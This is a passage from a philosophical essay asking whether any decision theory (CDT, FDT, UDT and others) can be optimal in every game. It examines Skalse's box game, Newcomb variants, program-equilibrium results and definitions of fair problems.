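This works only because the predictor simulates a follower of TDT no matter who is playing. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves a theorem about a game with *n* boxes in which the predictor instead uses the player's own credences about her choice. The predictor selects the lowest-numbered box that she gives a probability of 1/*n* or less of choosing, and every other box is a bad choice. Anyone with imperfect knowledge must then expect to choose badly with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n*. The game is hard for everyone, but it doesn't put one theory's followers at a disadvantage to another's, because the predictor treats them all in the same way.

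A theory X that permits taking either box in DP(X) looks more promising. A follower who happens to take the transparent box gets $1,000, the most anyone can get when the opaque box is empty. Skalse says this follower takes the opaque box and finds $2,000, but that must be a slip, since his rule leaves the opaque box empty whenever X permits taking it. He is still right that following X doesn't guarantee the best result, because X also permits taking the empty box.

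We could add an instruction to fix this. Let X+ be the theory "follow X, but in DP(X) take the transparent box". If X permits either box in DP(X), nobody does better in that game than followers of X+. But X+ is also a decision theory, so it has its own game, DP(X+), in which the contents of the opaque box depend on what X+ permits, and the same three cases arise. Adding an instruction for DP(X+) produces another theory with another game. Even a theory that contained every instruction in this series would have its own game.

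Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* tried a similar repair for a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills box B if a simulated follower of TDT takes one box. Real followers of TDT know that their choice will match the simulation's, so they take one box and get $1,000,000. Everyone else can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. A second TDT program that differs from the simulated one only in a source-code comment can detect the difference, infer that it isn't the simulated program and take both boxes too. But the predictor could have simulated the second program instead. The post also raises the worry that programs which treat near-copies as strangers will stop cooperating with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although one commenter thought a program could be written to avoid this.

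Finally, a theory might give different advice to agents with different priors, or starting credences. The organiser can then specify a prior as well as a theory. He puts $2,000 in the opaque box if the theory doesn't permit agents with that prior to take it, and followers with that prior face the same three cases as before.

### Players who can predict themselves

If a follower of X knows that she follows it and can work out what it permits in DP(X), she knows what is in the opaque box. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) show how such knowledge can lead to a contradiction. In their "Simplified Adversarial Offer", an artificial agent chooses between two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these payoffs by $2,000 gives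 the sums that a follower of X faces in DP(X) when X permits exactly one box.

Suppose the agent knows every logical consequence of the facts, including its own choice, and always takes the more valuable option. If it is going to take the first option, it knows that the second is worth 1, so it takes the second. If it is going to take the second, it knows that the second is worth 0, so it takes the first. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no such agent can exist.

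The same problem arises for a perfectly self-aware follower of CDT in DP(CDT). If CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box holds $2,000 and she should take it, but if CDT permits the opaque box, that box is empty and she should leave it. She can't settle on a 50% credence that the opaque box is full either, because the two boxes would then be equally good, CDT would permit both, and the opaque box would certainly be empty. This version of CDT escapes Skalse's proof only because it gives no consistent advice in the game.

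Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, discusses an older puzzle that is circular in the same way. Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total. A trustworthy man called Mr. Z promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box to earn the bonus would be a rational way to get $110, so Adam wouldn't receive the bonus. The same happens if he takes both boxes to earn it. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if tossing it were rational, he would forfeit the bonus and would have done better to take both boxes.

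Gaifman compares Mr. Z's promise to the sentence "this sentence is false", which looks meaningful but has no conditions under which it would be true. He argues that Adam must leave the promise out of his deliberation and take the $20. But the promise is meaningful to everyone else, and someone who chose on a whim would get the bonus. A follower of X who applied Gaifman's advice to DP(X) would avoid the contradiction by ignoring the rule for filling the opaque box, but a follower of Y could still use the rule to find the better box.

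Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the contradiction by dropping the assumption that agents know all logical consequences. Their agents face decision problems repeatedly, test hypotheses about what to do, and follow the ones that yield the rewards they predict. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 1/2" always predicts its reward correctly. The agents therefore learn to take the first option almost every time, and their average reward approaches 1/2. If X recommended learning in this way, its followers in DP(X) would come to take the transparent box for $1,000. The organiser would then put $2,000 in the opaque box, so X would give consistent advice but its followers would still earn less than followers of another theory who took the opaque box.

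### Two pairs of envelopes

Other ways of defeating a theory are simpler than Skalse's. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a forum post by the user Bentarm, describes a predictor who offers two envelopes. The right one contains $1,000. The left one is empty if the player uses theory A to choose, and otherwise contains $1 billion. Followers of A get at most $1,000, while everyone else can get $1 billion.

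This game refutes universal optimality, but we learn little about A from it, because anyone can invent a similar game to favour any theory. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives the example of Alphabetic Decision Theory, whose followers write down a description of each option and pick the one that comes first alphabetically. They do best if a predictor pays them $1,000 and tortures everyone else for a year.

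Bentarm expected readers to object to a predictor who rewards people for the theory they follow, and offered a second construction that rewards what they do. If theories A and B differ at all, they must recommend different acts in some game. In one such game, Scenario 1, followers of A perform act *a* and followers of B perform act *b*. In Scenario 2, the predictor has simulated how the player would act in Scenario 1. The left envelope contains $1,000,000 if the simulated player performed *b* and is otherwise empty. The right envelope always contains $1,000. Followers of A can get only $1,000, while followers of B can get $1,000,000.

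This construction has the same structure as Newcomb's Revenge, but it works for any two theories whose followers take the fuller envelope when they know which one it is. The predictor could also reward *a* instead of *b*, so for any two such theories, each does better than the other in some game. Even FDT can lose to Alphabetic Decision Theory. For example, Scenario 1 could be a choice between an apple worth $1 and a bond worth $100. The alphabetical agent takes the apple, while the follower of FDT takes the bond. If Scenario 2 rewards people who take the apple, the left envelope is full for the alphabetical agent, who takes it because "left" comes before "right".

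Commenters replied that the simulated agent doesn't know about Scenario 2 and would have taken it into account if she had. In one commenter's comparison, a stranger asks someone whether she prefers red or blue, and will pay her a million dollars if she shares his taste. Her best answer depends on how likely she is to meet a stranger who likes red rather than one who likes blue. Similarly, someone choosing a policy for both scenarios could give up a small gain in Scenario 1 if she thought Scenario 2 likely enough.

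This is a good reason not to regard a loss in Scenario 2 as a mistake, but it doesn't show that a decision theory can be optimal in every game, because whatever the agent would do in Scenario 1, some version of Scenario 2 rewards agents who would have done something else.

### Opponents who read the player's program

Bentarm got the idea from the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players meet for many rounds and can react to each other's earlier choices. One possible opponent, Always Defect, defects in every round. Another, Grim, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. A strategy does worse than it could have if it ever cooperates with Always Defect or if it begins by defecting against Grim. Every strategy has to begin by either cooperating or defecting, so none gets the best possible result against both.

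With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects against Grim earns $1,001,000 in the first round and $1,000 in each later round, for a total of $1,010,000 over ten rounds. A player who always cooperates with Grim earns $10,000,000. If the opponent is Always Defect instead, cooperating in the first round costs only $1,000.

The analogy with decision theories is imperfect, because a strategy loses here by having to make its first move before it knows its opponent, whereas the payoff criterion compares agents who have accurate beliefs about the game. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that no program is best against every opponent, even when each program can read the other's source code before a single round. For any program X, the proof uses an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with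 every other program. X can get at most $1,000 against this opponent, while any other program that defects gets $1,001,000.

That opponent identifies X by name, much as the first pair of envelopes identifies theory A. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if and only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with DefectBot, an opponent that always defects. Cooperating with DefectBot lowers a program's payoff, but it is the only way to make TrollBot cooperate, so no program can get the best possible result against both. TrollBot works like the second pair of envelopes, since it rewards a player for what she does in a different game.

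Barasz and colleagues have a more general result for what they call modal agents, which are programs whose choices depend only on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour towards them and towards certain simpler programs. If two modal agents ever behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So neither can do at least as well as the other against every opponent, which is what Bentarm argued informally for decision theories.

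A program can also fall short against an opponent that doesn't single it out. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of increasingly complicated opponents, whose conditions for cooperating get harder to verify. They state, omitting the proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will not reach mutual cooperation with any member of the family beyond some level of complexity, because the agent's ability to predict others is finite.

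Economists had reached a similar conclusion earlier. In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) studied two players whose computable algorithms are common knowledge. He showed that rational play is possible on many restricted sets of games and opponents, but that each set requires its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

### The rock marked $9

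*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, another forum post, uses bargaining to argue that every agent loses to some rival. LDT stands for logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT. In the post's "symmetrical ultimatum game", two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

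One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. Its demand never changes, so the best reply is to name $1. The proof analyzes how an arbitrary agent X plays against the rock.

| X against the $9 rock | Opponent in the game X loses | X's average | Rival that does better | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names $1 | X | At most $5 | The $9 rock | $9 |
| Sometimes names more | The $9 rock | Less than $1 | A rock marked $1 | $1 |

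In the first row, X can expect at most $5 against a copy of itself, because the two copies together get at most $10 and neither can expect more than the other. A rock in the copy's place gets $9, because X gives in to it. In the second row, X gets $1 when it gives in to the rock and nothing when it doesn't, so it averages less than $1, while a rock marked $1 always gets $1.

Imitating the $9 rock may not work for X. An opponent that follows LDT can give in to a natural rock but refuse to give in to an agent that turned itself into one, or to a robot that someone built to demand $9. A follower of LDT in this game would get more if she had been a rock all along, but she gains nothing by becoming one. The post presents this as a problem for people who think followers of LDT will never regret their theory because they can always copy whatever does better.

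Some commenters thought LDT had a better answer to greedy demands, which is to give in only part of the time. Suppose X names $1 with a probability of just under 5/9 whenever its opponent demands $9, and otherwise names more. Anyone who demands $9 then averages slightly less than $5, which is worse than an equal split. If X also treats natural rocks this way, the second row of the table applies, because X averages about 56 cents against the $9 rock while a rock marked $1 would get the full dollar. If X makes an exception for natural rocks, the first row applies, and some rival again does better than X.

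Another commenter objected that a rock has no preferences, so it can't be more or less rational than anything. The proof also works if we replace the rock with a person who follows the rule "name $9 in this game, whoever the opponent is". X must either always name $1 against her or sometimes name more, which are the same two cases as before.

### What the proofs assume

The constructions require different things of the organiser or opponent, and of the player.

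| Construction | What the organiser or opponent must be able to do | What the player must know |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse's box game | Compute what X permits in the game | How the organiser filled the opaque box |
| First pair of envelopes | Detect whether the player is using A | The rule, and whether she is using A |
| Second pair of envelopes | Simulate the player in Scenario 1 | The rule, and what she would do in Scenario 1 |
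| Symmetrical ultimatum game | Recognise a rock and respond to it | Who her opponent is |

Skalse's organiser has to compute what X permits in a game whose description mentions that computation. This circularity need not prevent him from setting up the game, because logicians have standard techniques for writing programs that refer to their own code, and Barasz and colleagues use them throughout their paper. But the computation has to finish, and it never would if X told its followers to work out the contents of the box by simulating the organiser, who was himself simulating X. Skalse replies that an agent can use X only if X is computable. This requirement is reasonable for theories that real agents could follow, but it leaves out theories that describe only ideal reasoners with unlimited logical knowledge.

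His proof doesn't require a follower of X to know which theory she follows, because the payoffs in his table are the same whatever she believes about herself. But if followers of X and Y know their own theories, they assign different probabilities to the contents of the opaque box given each choice, so a defender of X could argue that they aren't facing the same problem.

The post assumes that X knows the rules of the symmetrical ultimatum game and who its opponent is. If X didn't know its opponent, it would have to play the same way against everyone, and both rows of the table would still hold. But X's poor result against the $9 rock could then be due to ignorance, which the payoff criterion is supposed to rule out.

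### What follows from them

If we accept these games, every theory that gives advice in them loses to some rival somewhere:

$$\forall T\ \exists G\ \exists T':\ V(T',G) > V(T,G)$$

This contradicts universal optimality. In Skalse's third case, the contradiction arises only if some followers of the theory take the opaque box, since those who take the transparent one do as well as anyone.

The game *G* depends on the theory *T*. The proofs don't produce a single game in which every theory loses to another:

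$$\exists G\ \forall T\ \exists T':\ V(T',G) > V(T,G)$$

No single game with a highest payoff can defeat every decision theory, since some theory must perform best in it. One commenter on Bentarm's post tried to defeat every sensible theory at once by offering $1 billion to anyone who, in Scenario 1, would recite the first prime number, the fourth, the ninth and so on up to the hundredth. Followers of all sensible theories would miss the prize and do equally badly, losing only to followers of a theory that recommends reciting primes for no reason.

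The proofs also don't show that the rival is a better theory overall. The $9 rock gets nothing when it plays against another $9 rock, and the $1 rock gets only $1 from an opponent who would have accepted an equal split. Skalse's Y may differ from X in only one answer, and followers of Y lose in DP(Y).

A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes another variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a higher payoff is weak evidence for a decision theory. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT or a follower of TDT in this game, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. Followers of TDT take one box and average $500,000, while followers of CDT take both and average $501,000. But box B is full half the time only because followers of TDT take one box. If they took both, box B would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000.

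The forum post *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes whether another agent would have done better from whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. In DP(X), the answers can differ. If X permits only the transparent box, a follower of Y gets $1,000 more than a follower of X. But if X had permitted only the opaque box, its followers would have got nothing. A defender of X can therefore accept that Y's followers end up richer and still say that X gave the right advice.

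A decision theory can still be optimal in a more limited sense. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a theorem about a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, that searches for proofs about the results of its acts. The theorem covers games in which agents who perform the same act provably get the same outcome. In any such game, UDT does at least as well as any rival theory that the formal framework can express, if UDT's proof system is strong enough to establish what the rival would do and what it would get. The strength required depends on the game and the rival, so the theorem doesn't provide one version of UDT that is best in every game.

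## Excluding unfair games

The theorem about UDT covers only games in which everyone who performs the same act gets the same outcome. Many supporters of the payoff criterion want a restriction like this. They concede that no theory is best in every game and claim only that some theory is best in every *fair* game. In a fair game, payoffs depend on what people do and not on which theory they follow. The restriction is appealing because nobody thinks worse of a theory just because a demon could kill its followers. But the restriction needs a definition of fairness that excludes the games built to defeat every theory and keeps games like Newcomb's problem, without assuming that one of the competing theories is correct.

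### Definitions of fairness

Yudkowsky defined unfair games when he introduced TDT, in reply to defenders of CDT who say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational choices. He described a predictor who does discriminate. She hates followers of some theory Q, so she examines each player beforehand and leaves box B empty for them. A follower of Q can do nothing about this, and every player takes both boxes because nobody gains by leaving one behind. Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes a player will take. She would put the million in box B even for someone who takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet.

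Yudkowsky calls a game *decision-determined* if its mechanism, the procedure that computes each player's payoff, can be described without referring to "any property of an agent except the decision-type", which is the sort of choice the agent makes in some decision. That decision must be one "that the agent faces in the past or future of the dilemma". The mechanism may involve chance, as when a predictor fills box B for only 90% of one-boxers.

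In an *action-determined* game, the mechanism can refer to nothing about the agent "except an action the agent has already actually taken". Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills box B before the player acts. Nozick's original version is neither decision-determined nor action-determined, because the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

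The condition applies to the mechanism because a record of past results can be misleading. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. The outcome seems to depend only on the choice. But people with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after taking B, and by coincidence none of them has taken it. If they know about the gene, they should take B despite the record.

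Later definitions are shorter. Arbital's *Fair problem class* counts games as fair if "agents' payoffs depend only on their choices and policies, not directly on their algorithm". A game that pays $10 to everyone who chooses X is fair, but a game that pays only those who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares require agents to have accurate beliefs and say that the outcome of a fair game "depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand".

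Greene calls a game "theory-extensional" if the conditions for reward and punishment "do not essentially reference the decision-making theory that the agent employs". He contrasts such games with one in which a demon kills followers of CDT. He argues that their deaths wouldn't count against CDT, just as a flu treatment wouldn't be worse than a placebo if someone poisoned all the patients who took it.

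The table shows which games each definition admits if we read it literally.

| Game | Action-determined | Decision-determined | Arbital | Yudkowsky and Soares | Greene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demon who kills followers of CDT | No | No | No | No | No |
| Envelopes that depend on the player's theory | No | No | No | No | No |
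| Envelopes that depend on her act in Scenario 1 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Skalse's box game | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Ultimatum game against a $9 rock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ultimatum game against an agent who gives in only to natural rocks | No | No | No | No | Unclear |

The transparent Newcomb problem isn't decision-determined because a player who would take both full boxes usually finds box B empty. She then doesn't face the choice the predictor asked about, unless we count choosing when box B is full and choosing when it is empty as the same decision. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem because someone who wouldn't pay usually dies in the desert before anyone can ask her for the money. Yudkowsky nevertheless used the hitchhiker to defend his definition. The later definitions admit both games by letting payoffs depend on policies or counterfactual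 behaviour.

A reader of *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* objected that the ultimatum game is unfair by Arbital's definition. The opponent gives in to natural rocks but not to people who imitate them, so it is responding to the player's algorithm. Greene's definition is harder to apply, because the opponent responds to where a demand came from, which isn't quite the same as responding to the decision theory behind it.

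### Games that reward choices in other games

Arbital and Greene both count as fair the envelope games that reward a player for what she would do in Scenario 1, because her policy covers Scenario 1 and the reward doesn't depend on which theory produced that policy. But Bentarm's argument showed that for any two theories whose followers take the fuller envelope when they can identify it, each beats the other in some game of this kind. So no such theory can be best in every game that Arbital's wording allows. The FDT paper's definition avoids this result with the phrase "in the dilemma at hand".

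*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, excludes these games in a different way. In its fair games, predictors can simulate a player's choices perfectly but can't see her decision theory, and the player knows in advance what kinds of simulation she might be in. A simulated player must also know this, and she can't tell that she is simulated.

This changes the result in Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem. If the simulated follower of FDT knows that the Revenge is the game that pays, she takes both boxes in the original. The real player then finds the million and leaves with $1,001,000, the same as a follower of CDT. She does worse only if her simulated counterpart believes that she is really playing Newcomb's problem.

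One reader asked how the simulated player could know which game the real player was facing. The post's author replied with an example in which the player cares equally about two possible games. "Mini Newcomb" has prizes of $1 and $1,000. "Bloody Revenge" has prizes of $1 million and $1 billion, and awards the larger prize to people who would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb. An FDT follower who might be in either game takes both boxes in Mini Newcomb, giving up about $1,000 for a chance at $1 billion. The author accepts that Mini Newcomb then has no correct answer by itself. The answer depends on which games are in play and how much weight each one has. Fairness in this sense can be checked only for a collection of games.

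These conditions also weaken the contrast between FDT and CDT. As another reader observed, a follower of CDT who might be the simulation can *cause* the real box to be full. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation and cares about the real player's money, taking one box gains her $500,000 on average and costs her $500. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and FDT loses its advantage over CDT there.

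The post also gives a reason for ignoring unfair games. Every game that pays people for following CDT has a mirror image that pays them for following FDT. Newcomb's Revenge also has a mirror image, "Newcomb's Apology", which rewards people who would take *one* box in the original. If we give each game the same weight as its mirror image, the gains and losses cancel, and only the fair games affect the ranking.

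The result depends on which games we pair. With a perfect predictor, followers of FDT get $999,000 more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 less in the Revenge. Schwarz saw no reason to think either game was more likely than the other. If we weight them equally and leave out the Apology, followers of FDT get $1,000 less in total across the two games.

### Should predictions count?

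Defenders of CDT could insist that only action-determined games count. Yudkowsky claims that no kind of agent does better in these games than a follower of CDT, so CDT would have an optimality result of its own.

He also states an objection they could make to any wider class. The purpose of making decisions is to bring about good results by acting. A predictor who responds to the decision itself adds an effect unrelated to this purpose, much as if she paid people for believing that the sky is green.

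Yudkowsky replies with Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose a driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue a stranded hitchhiker and would receive $100 if she paid him in town. He could try to rescue only people who will pay without having any opinion about rationality. To him, stranded people could be two kinds of black box, one of which produces $100 when he carries it to town. People predict one another for ordinary selfish reasons, so a class of games that excludes predictions leaves out part of real life. Yudkowsky adds that CDT still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though he thinks the theory is suited only to games in which dispositions have no effect apart from the acts they lead to.

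This is a good argument for studying games with predictors. But two-boxers deny that comparing payoffs in those games measures rationality, and the argument doesn't show that it does.

### An optimal agent for decision-determined games

Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria who does at least as well as anyone else in every decision-determined game whose mechanism she knows. Let $f_G(d)$ be the expected payoff in game *G* for an agent who makes choice *d*. In a decision-determined game, this function is the same for everyone, so a follower of theory *T* who makes choice $d_T$ gets $f_G(d_T)$. Gloria works out the function and makes the choice with the highest value. For every theory *T*,

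$$V(\text{Gloria},G)=\max_d f_G(d)\ \geq\ f_G(d_T)=V(T,G)$$

For example, if Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, Gloria calculates that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. She takes one box, without needing to believe that her choice affects its contents.

The proof is short because its assumptions nearly imply the conclusion. If payoffs depend only on what people choose, nobody can do better than an agent who knows the payoff of each choice and picks the highest. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this alone makes Gloria rational. Her method also gives no guidance when a game is not decision-determined or when she doesn't fully know its mechanism.

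In Skalse's box game, that knowledge can be impossible to have. If we read the definitions literally, DP(Gloria) is decision-determined, and even action-determined, because the organiser examines a theory, not the player. But Gloria would run into the same contradiction as a perfectly self-aware follower of CDT in DP(CDT), so she can't know $f_G$ in this game, and the proof doesn't apply. Yudkowsky's claim about CDT needs the same qualification.

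The theorem about UDT avoids the difficulty by allowing UDT's proof system to vary in strength. Suppose X is a version of UDT with a fixed proof system, and we can express DP(X) in the theorem's formal framework. The theorem applies to DP(X) because everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount. A stronger version of UDT can prove which box X takes, work out what the opaque box contains and do at least as well as any given rival. But the stronger version has its own box game, where only a still stronger version has this advantage, so the theorem is compatible with Skalse's result.

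### Is the box game unfair?

Skalse's box game is hard to exclude because the contents of the boxes depend on what X recommends, not on who is choosing. The organiser would fill the boxes the same way even if no follower of X ever played. In the variant of Newcomb's problem in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Box B likewise holds $1,000,000 for every player, because a simulated follower of TDT takes one box.

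The best reply is that the same choice has different consequences for the two players. Suppose X permits only the transparent box. If an X follower's procedure had produced the answer "opaque" instead, the organiser's calculation would have produced it too, and he would have left the opaque box empty. His calculation does not depend in this way on the answer a Y follower's procedure produces.

| Output of the player's procedure | Payoff for a follower of X | Payoff for a follower of Y |
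|---|---|---|
| "Transparent" | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| "Opaque" | $0 | $2,000 |

The follower of X takes the better of her two options. She ends up poorer because she runs the procedure that the organiser examined. Someone with a different procedure could behave exactly the same way without affecting the boxes. On this view, the outcome depends on more than behaviour, so the FDT paper's definition excludes the game.

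The reply works only if we imagine hypothetical acts the way FDT does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that FDT's followers imagine every instance of their function changing together, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that such worlds are logically impossible. A follower of CDT instead imagines that the organiser has already left, the opaque box holds $2,000, and anyone who takes it will get the money, including a follower of X. Both columns of the table would then be the same, and the game would be fair.

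In Newcomb's problem, the two ways of supposing an act give the opposite verdicts.

| Way of supposing an act | Newcomb's problem | Skalse's box game |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: keep the contents of the boxes fixed | Unfair | Fair |
| FDT: change every instance of the procedure | Fair | Unfair |

We can suppose that a player in Newcomb's problem chooses differently in two ways. If we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, a player whose box B is full gets more from either choice than a player whose box B is empty, so the same act pays different people different amounts. If we instead suppose that the player's decision procedure gives a different output, the prediction changes with it, and this holds for every player. A defender of FDT who excludes the box game but keeps Newcomb's problem therefore relies on the second way of supposing acts, which is in dispute.

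Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, made a similar objection after refereeing the FDT paper for a journal. He asked what "depends on" means in its definition of fairness. If it refers to evidence, he wrote, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT. If it refers to what would happen under various suppositions, defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the player can't control. He granted that followers of FDT do better in many fair games, though not all, on one reading, but he thought that reading was "tailored to FDT". A reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* likewise proposed a definition that excludes Newcomb's problem, because the predictor punishes people for taking the most useful option in their situation, if "useful" has its usual causal meaning.

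XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT, illustrates Schwarz's point about evidence. A homeowner hears that she may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor learns whether she has them and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if she has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would refuse.

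Suppose that 10% of houses have termites. People who would pay lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $100,000. CDT and FDT recommend refusing. But among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. A follower of EDT, who pays, can argue that this second comparison is the right one because she has received the letter. Without an agreed meaning for "depends on", requiring games to be fair doesn't settle which average to use.

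### Opponents who follow the theory

A simpler way to exclude the box game is to ban any game whose rules refer to a particular decision theory. This requires no claims about impossible worlds. But it would also ban games against opponents who follow the theory, and *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that we can't reasonably exclude those.

For any class of permitted games, we can call an agent permitted only if the class includes games against it. If the class also includes games against the $9 rock, the ultimatum proof works for any permitted agent X, because some rival does better than X either in the game against X or in the game against the rock. We could call X the best agent for a class only by leaving out games against X itself. The author compares this to saying that the best racer in a race for tortoises is a hare. Games against X also matter in practice, since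 someone who follows a theory may well meet other people who follow it.

The reader who had cited Arbital replied that games against one's own copy are reasonable, but that a game against a follower of LDT may still be unfair if she reacts to *how* the other player reaches a decision. He added that nobody can profit by building a $9 rock, because an opponent who knew why someone had built it would give in so rarely that the rock averaged slightly less than $5.

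This answers the version in which the opponent distinguishes natural rocks from imitations, but the proof works without it. Suppose players who follow X consider only the number they expect the other player to name, and name $1 whenever they expect $9. Anyone who can be relied on to name $9 then gets $9 from them, whatever her reasons. A follower of X still can't average more than $5, because her opponent reasons just as she does and they can't both get $9. Under the rules, equal demands get equal payoffs, and she loses because her demand can't change while her opponent's stays the same. A defender of FDT could call this unfair for the same reason as the box game, but would again be relying on FDT's way of supposing an act.

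Some opponents are unfair by Arbital's definition without referring to any decision theory. FairBot is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. If two programs would both cooperate but FairBot can prove this about only one of them, it cooperates with that one and defects against the other. Since the two programs make the same choice, the difference is due to their algorithms. Yet FairBot isn't biased against any decision theory, and defecting without a proof seems sensible.

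FairBot also makes it harder to say what the best possible result is. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such programs running on computers in separate rooms. Each proves that the other will cooperate and decides to cooperate before the other has printed its answer. Neither answer causes the other, but no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it. With the payoffs used earlier, a table would list $1,001,000 as a possible result for FairBot's opponent, although no agent could get it. The paper concludes that we need to rethink what an optimal decision is for an algorithm whose source code others can read.

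Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful sense of optimality among modal agents, which ignore details such as names and comments. Ignoring these details removes the crudest kind of unfairness, but they still found several obstacles, which they compare to earlier impossibility results by Canning and Luca Anderlini for programs that read each other's code. One obstacle is TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot. The FDT paper's definition of fairness would exclude TrollBot because it rewards behaviour in a different game, but Arbital's would admit it if we count that behaviour as part of a program's policy.

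### Procreation

Most arguments about fairness concern games designed to defeat a theory. Schwarz instead describes a man who is deciding whether to have children and is sure that having them would make him miserable. The man would rather live miserably than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

If the man follows FDT, he reasons that his father used the same decision procedure as he does. If FDT had recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having them, and he is miserable. A follower of CDT with the same kind of father treats his existence as settled, so he has no children and lives happily.

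The forum user Heighn objected that the case is unfair because it punishes people "for following FDT in the first place". *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* recounts omnizoid's reply that these people could do better by following CDT, and Heighn's answer that following CDT wasn't an option because the man was choosing only whether to have children. omnizoid responded that people who take his advice are happy and people who take Heighn's are miserable. A one-boxer could say much the same about the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, but omnizoid doesn't accept that the richer players there chose rationally.

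Heighn proposed a version he considered fairer, in which the father follows whatever theory his child follows. He also discussed a version in which the father follows CDT.

| Father's theory | Child who follows FDT | Child who follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| FDT (Schwarz's case) | Miserable | Happy |
| CDT | Probably never born | Probably never born |
| Same as the child's | Miserable | Probably never born |

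Heighn claimed that a follower of FDT whose father followed CDT would live happily, while a follower of CDT with such a father wouldn't exist. This must be a mistake, because a father who follows CDT would probably have no children, whatever theory they would have followed. Only the version in the last row favours FDT, because it compares a follower of FDT whose father followed FDT with a follower of CDT whose father followed CDT. Schwarz gives both followers the same father.

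We could change Skalse's box game in the same way by having the organiser examine the player's own theory instead of always X. Nobody could then get more than $1,000, and followers of FDT would get that full amount. Making the rules refer to each player's own theory removes the disadvantage in both games. But the original games are still possible, and Schwarz's requires nothing stranger than a father who followed FDT. Heighn's complaint that the game punishes people for their theory is also too strong, because the father made his decision without knowing which theory his son would follow.

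A commenter on Schwarz's blog argued that the case is impossible. If every man in the family followed FDT and faced the same choice, each had children only because his own existence had depended on his father deciding the same way. But the family line must begin with a man whose existence didn't depend on his father's decision. He would have had no children, so none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz replied that he had never meant the connection between father and son to be certain. When it is only probable, followers of FDT can face this situation, and he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better than followers of CDT.

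Greene's causal test seems to favour CDT in Schwarz's version. The test begins when the son could adopt a theory, after his father has decided. Adopting FDT would then make him miserable, and adopting CDT would not. Heighn's version is closer to a test of what Greene calls an "agent generator", the process that produces agents. A family whose members all follow FDT continues, though they are miserable, while one whose members all follow CDT probably dies out.

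## Whether two agents are playing the same game

Schwarz and Heighn disagree partly about when two people face the same game. If the games differ, one person may end up happier or richer for reasons unrelated to how well she chose.

### Three kinds of sameness

Skalse distinguishes three ways two people's situations can be equivalent. They are *physically* equivalent if the possible states, the available acts, the effects of those acts and the utilities of the outcomes are the same. They are *experientially* equivalent if both people observe the same things before they choose. They are *epistemically* equivalent if both people assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose. People in physically equivalent situations usually make the same observations, and people who make the same observations usually assign the same probabilities.

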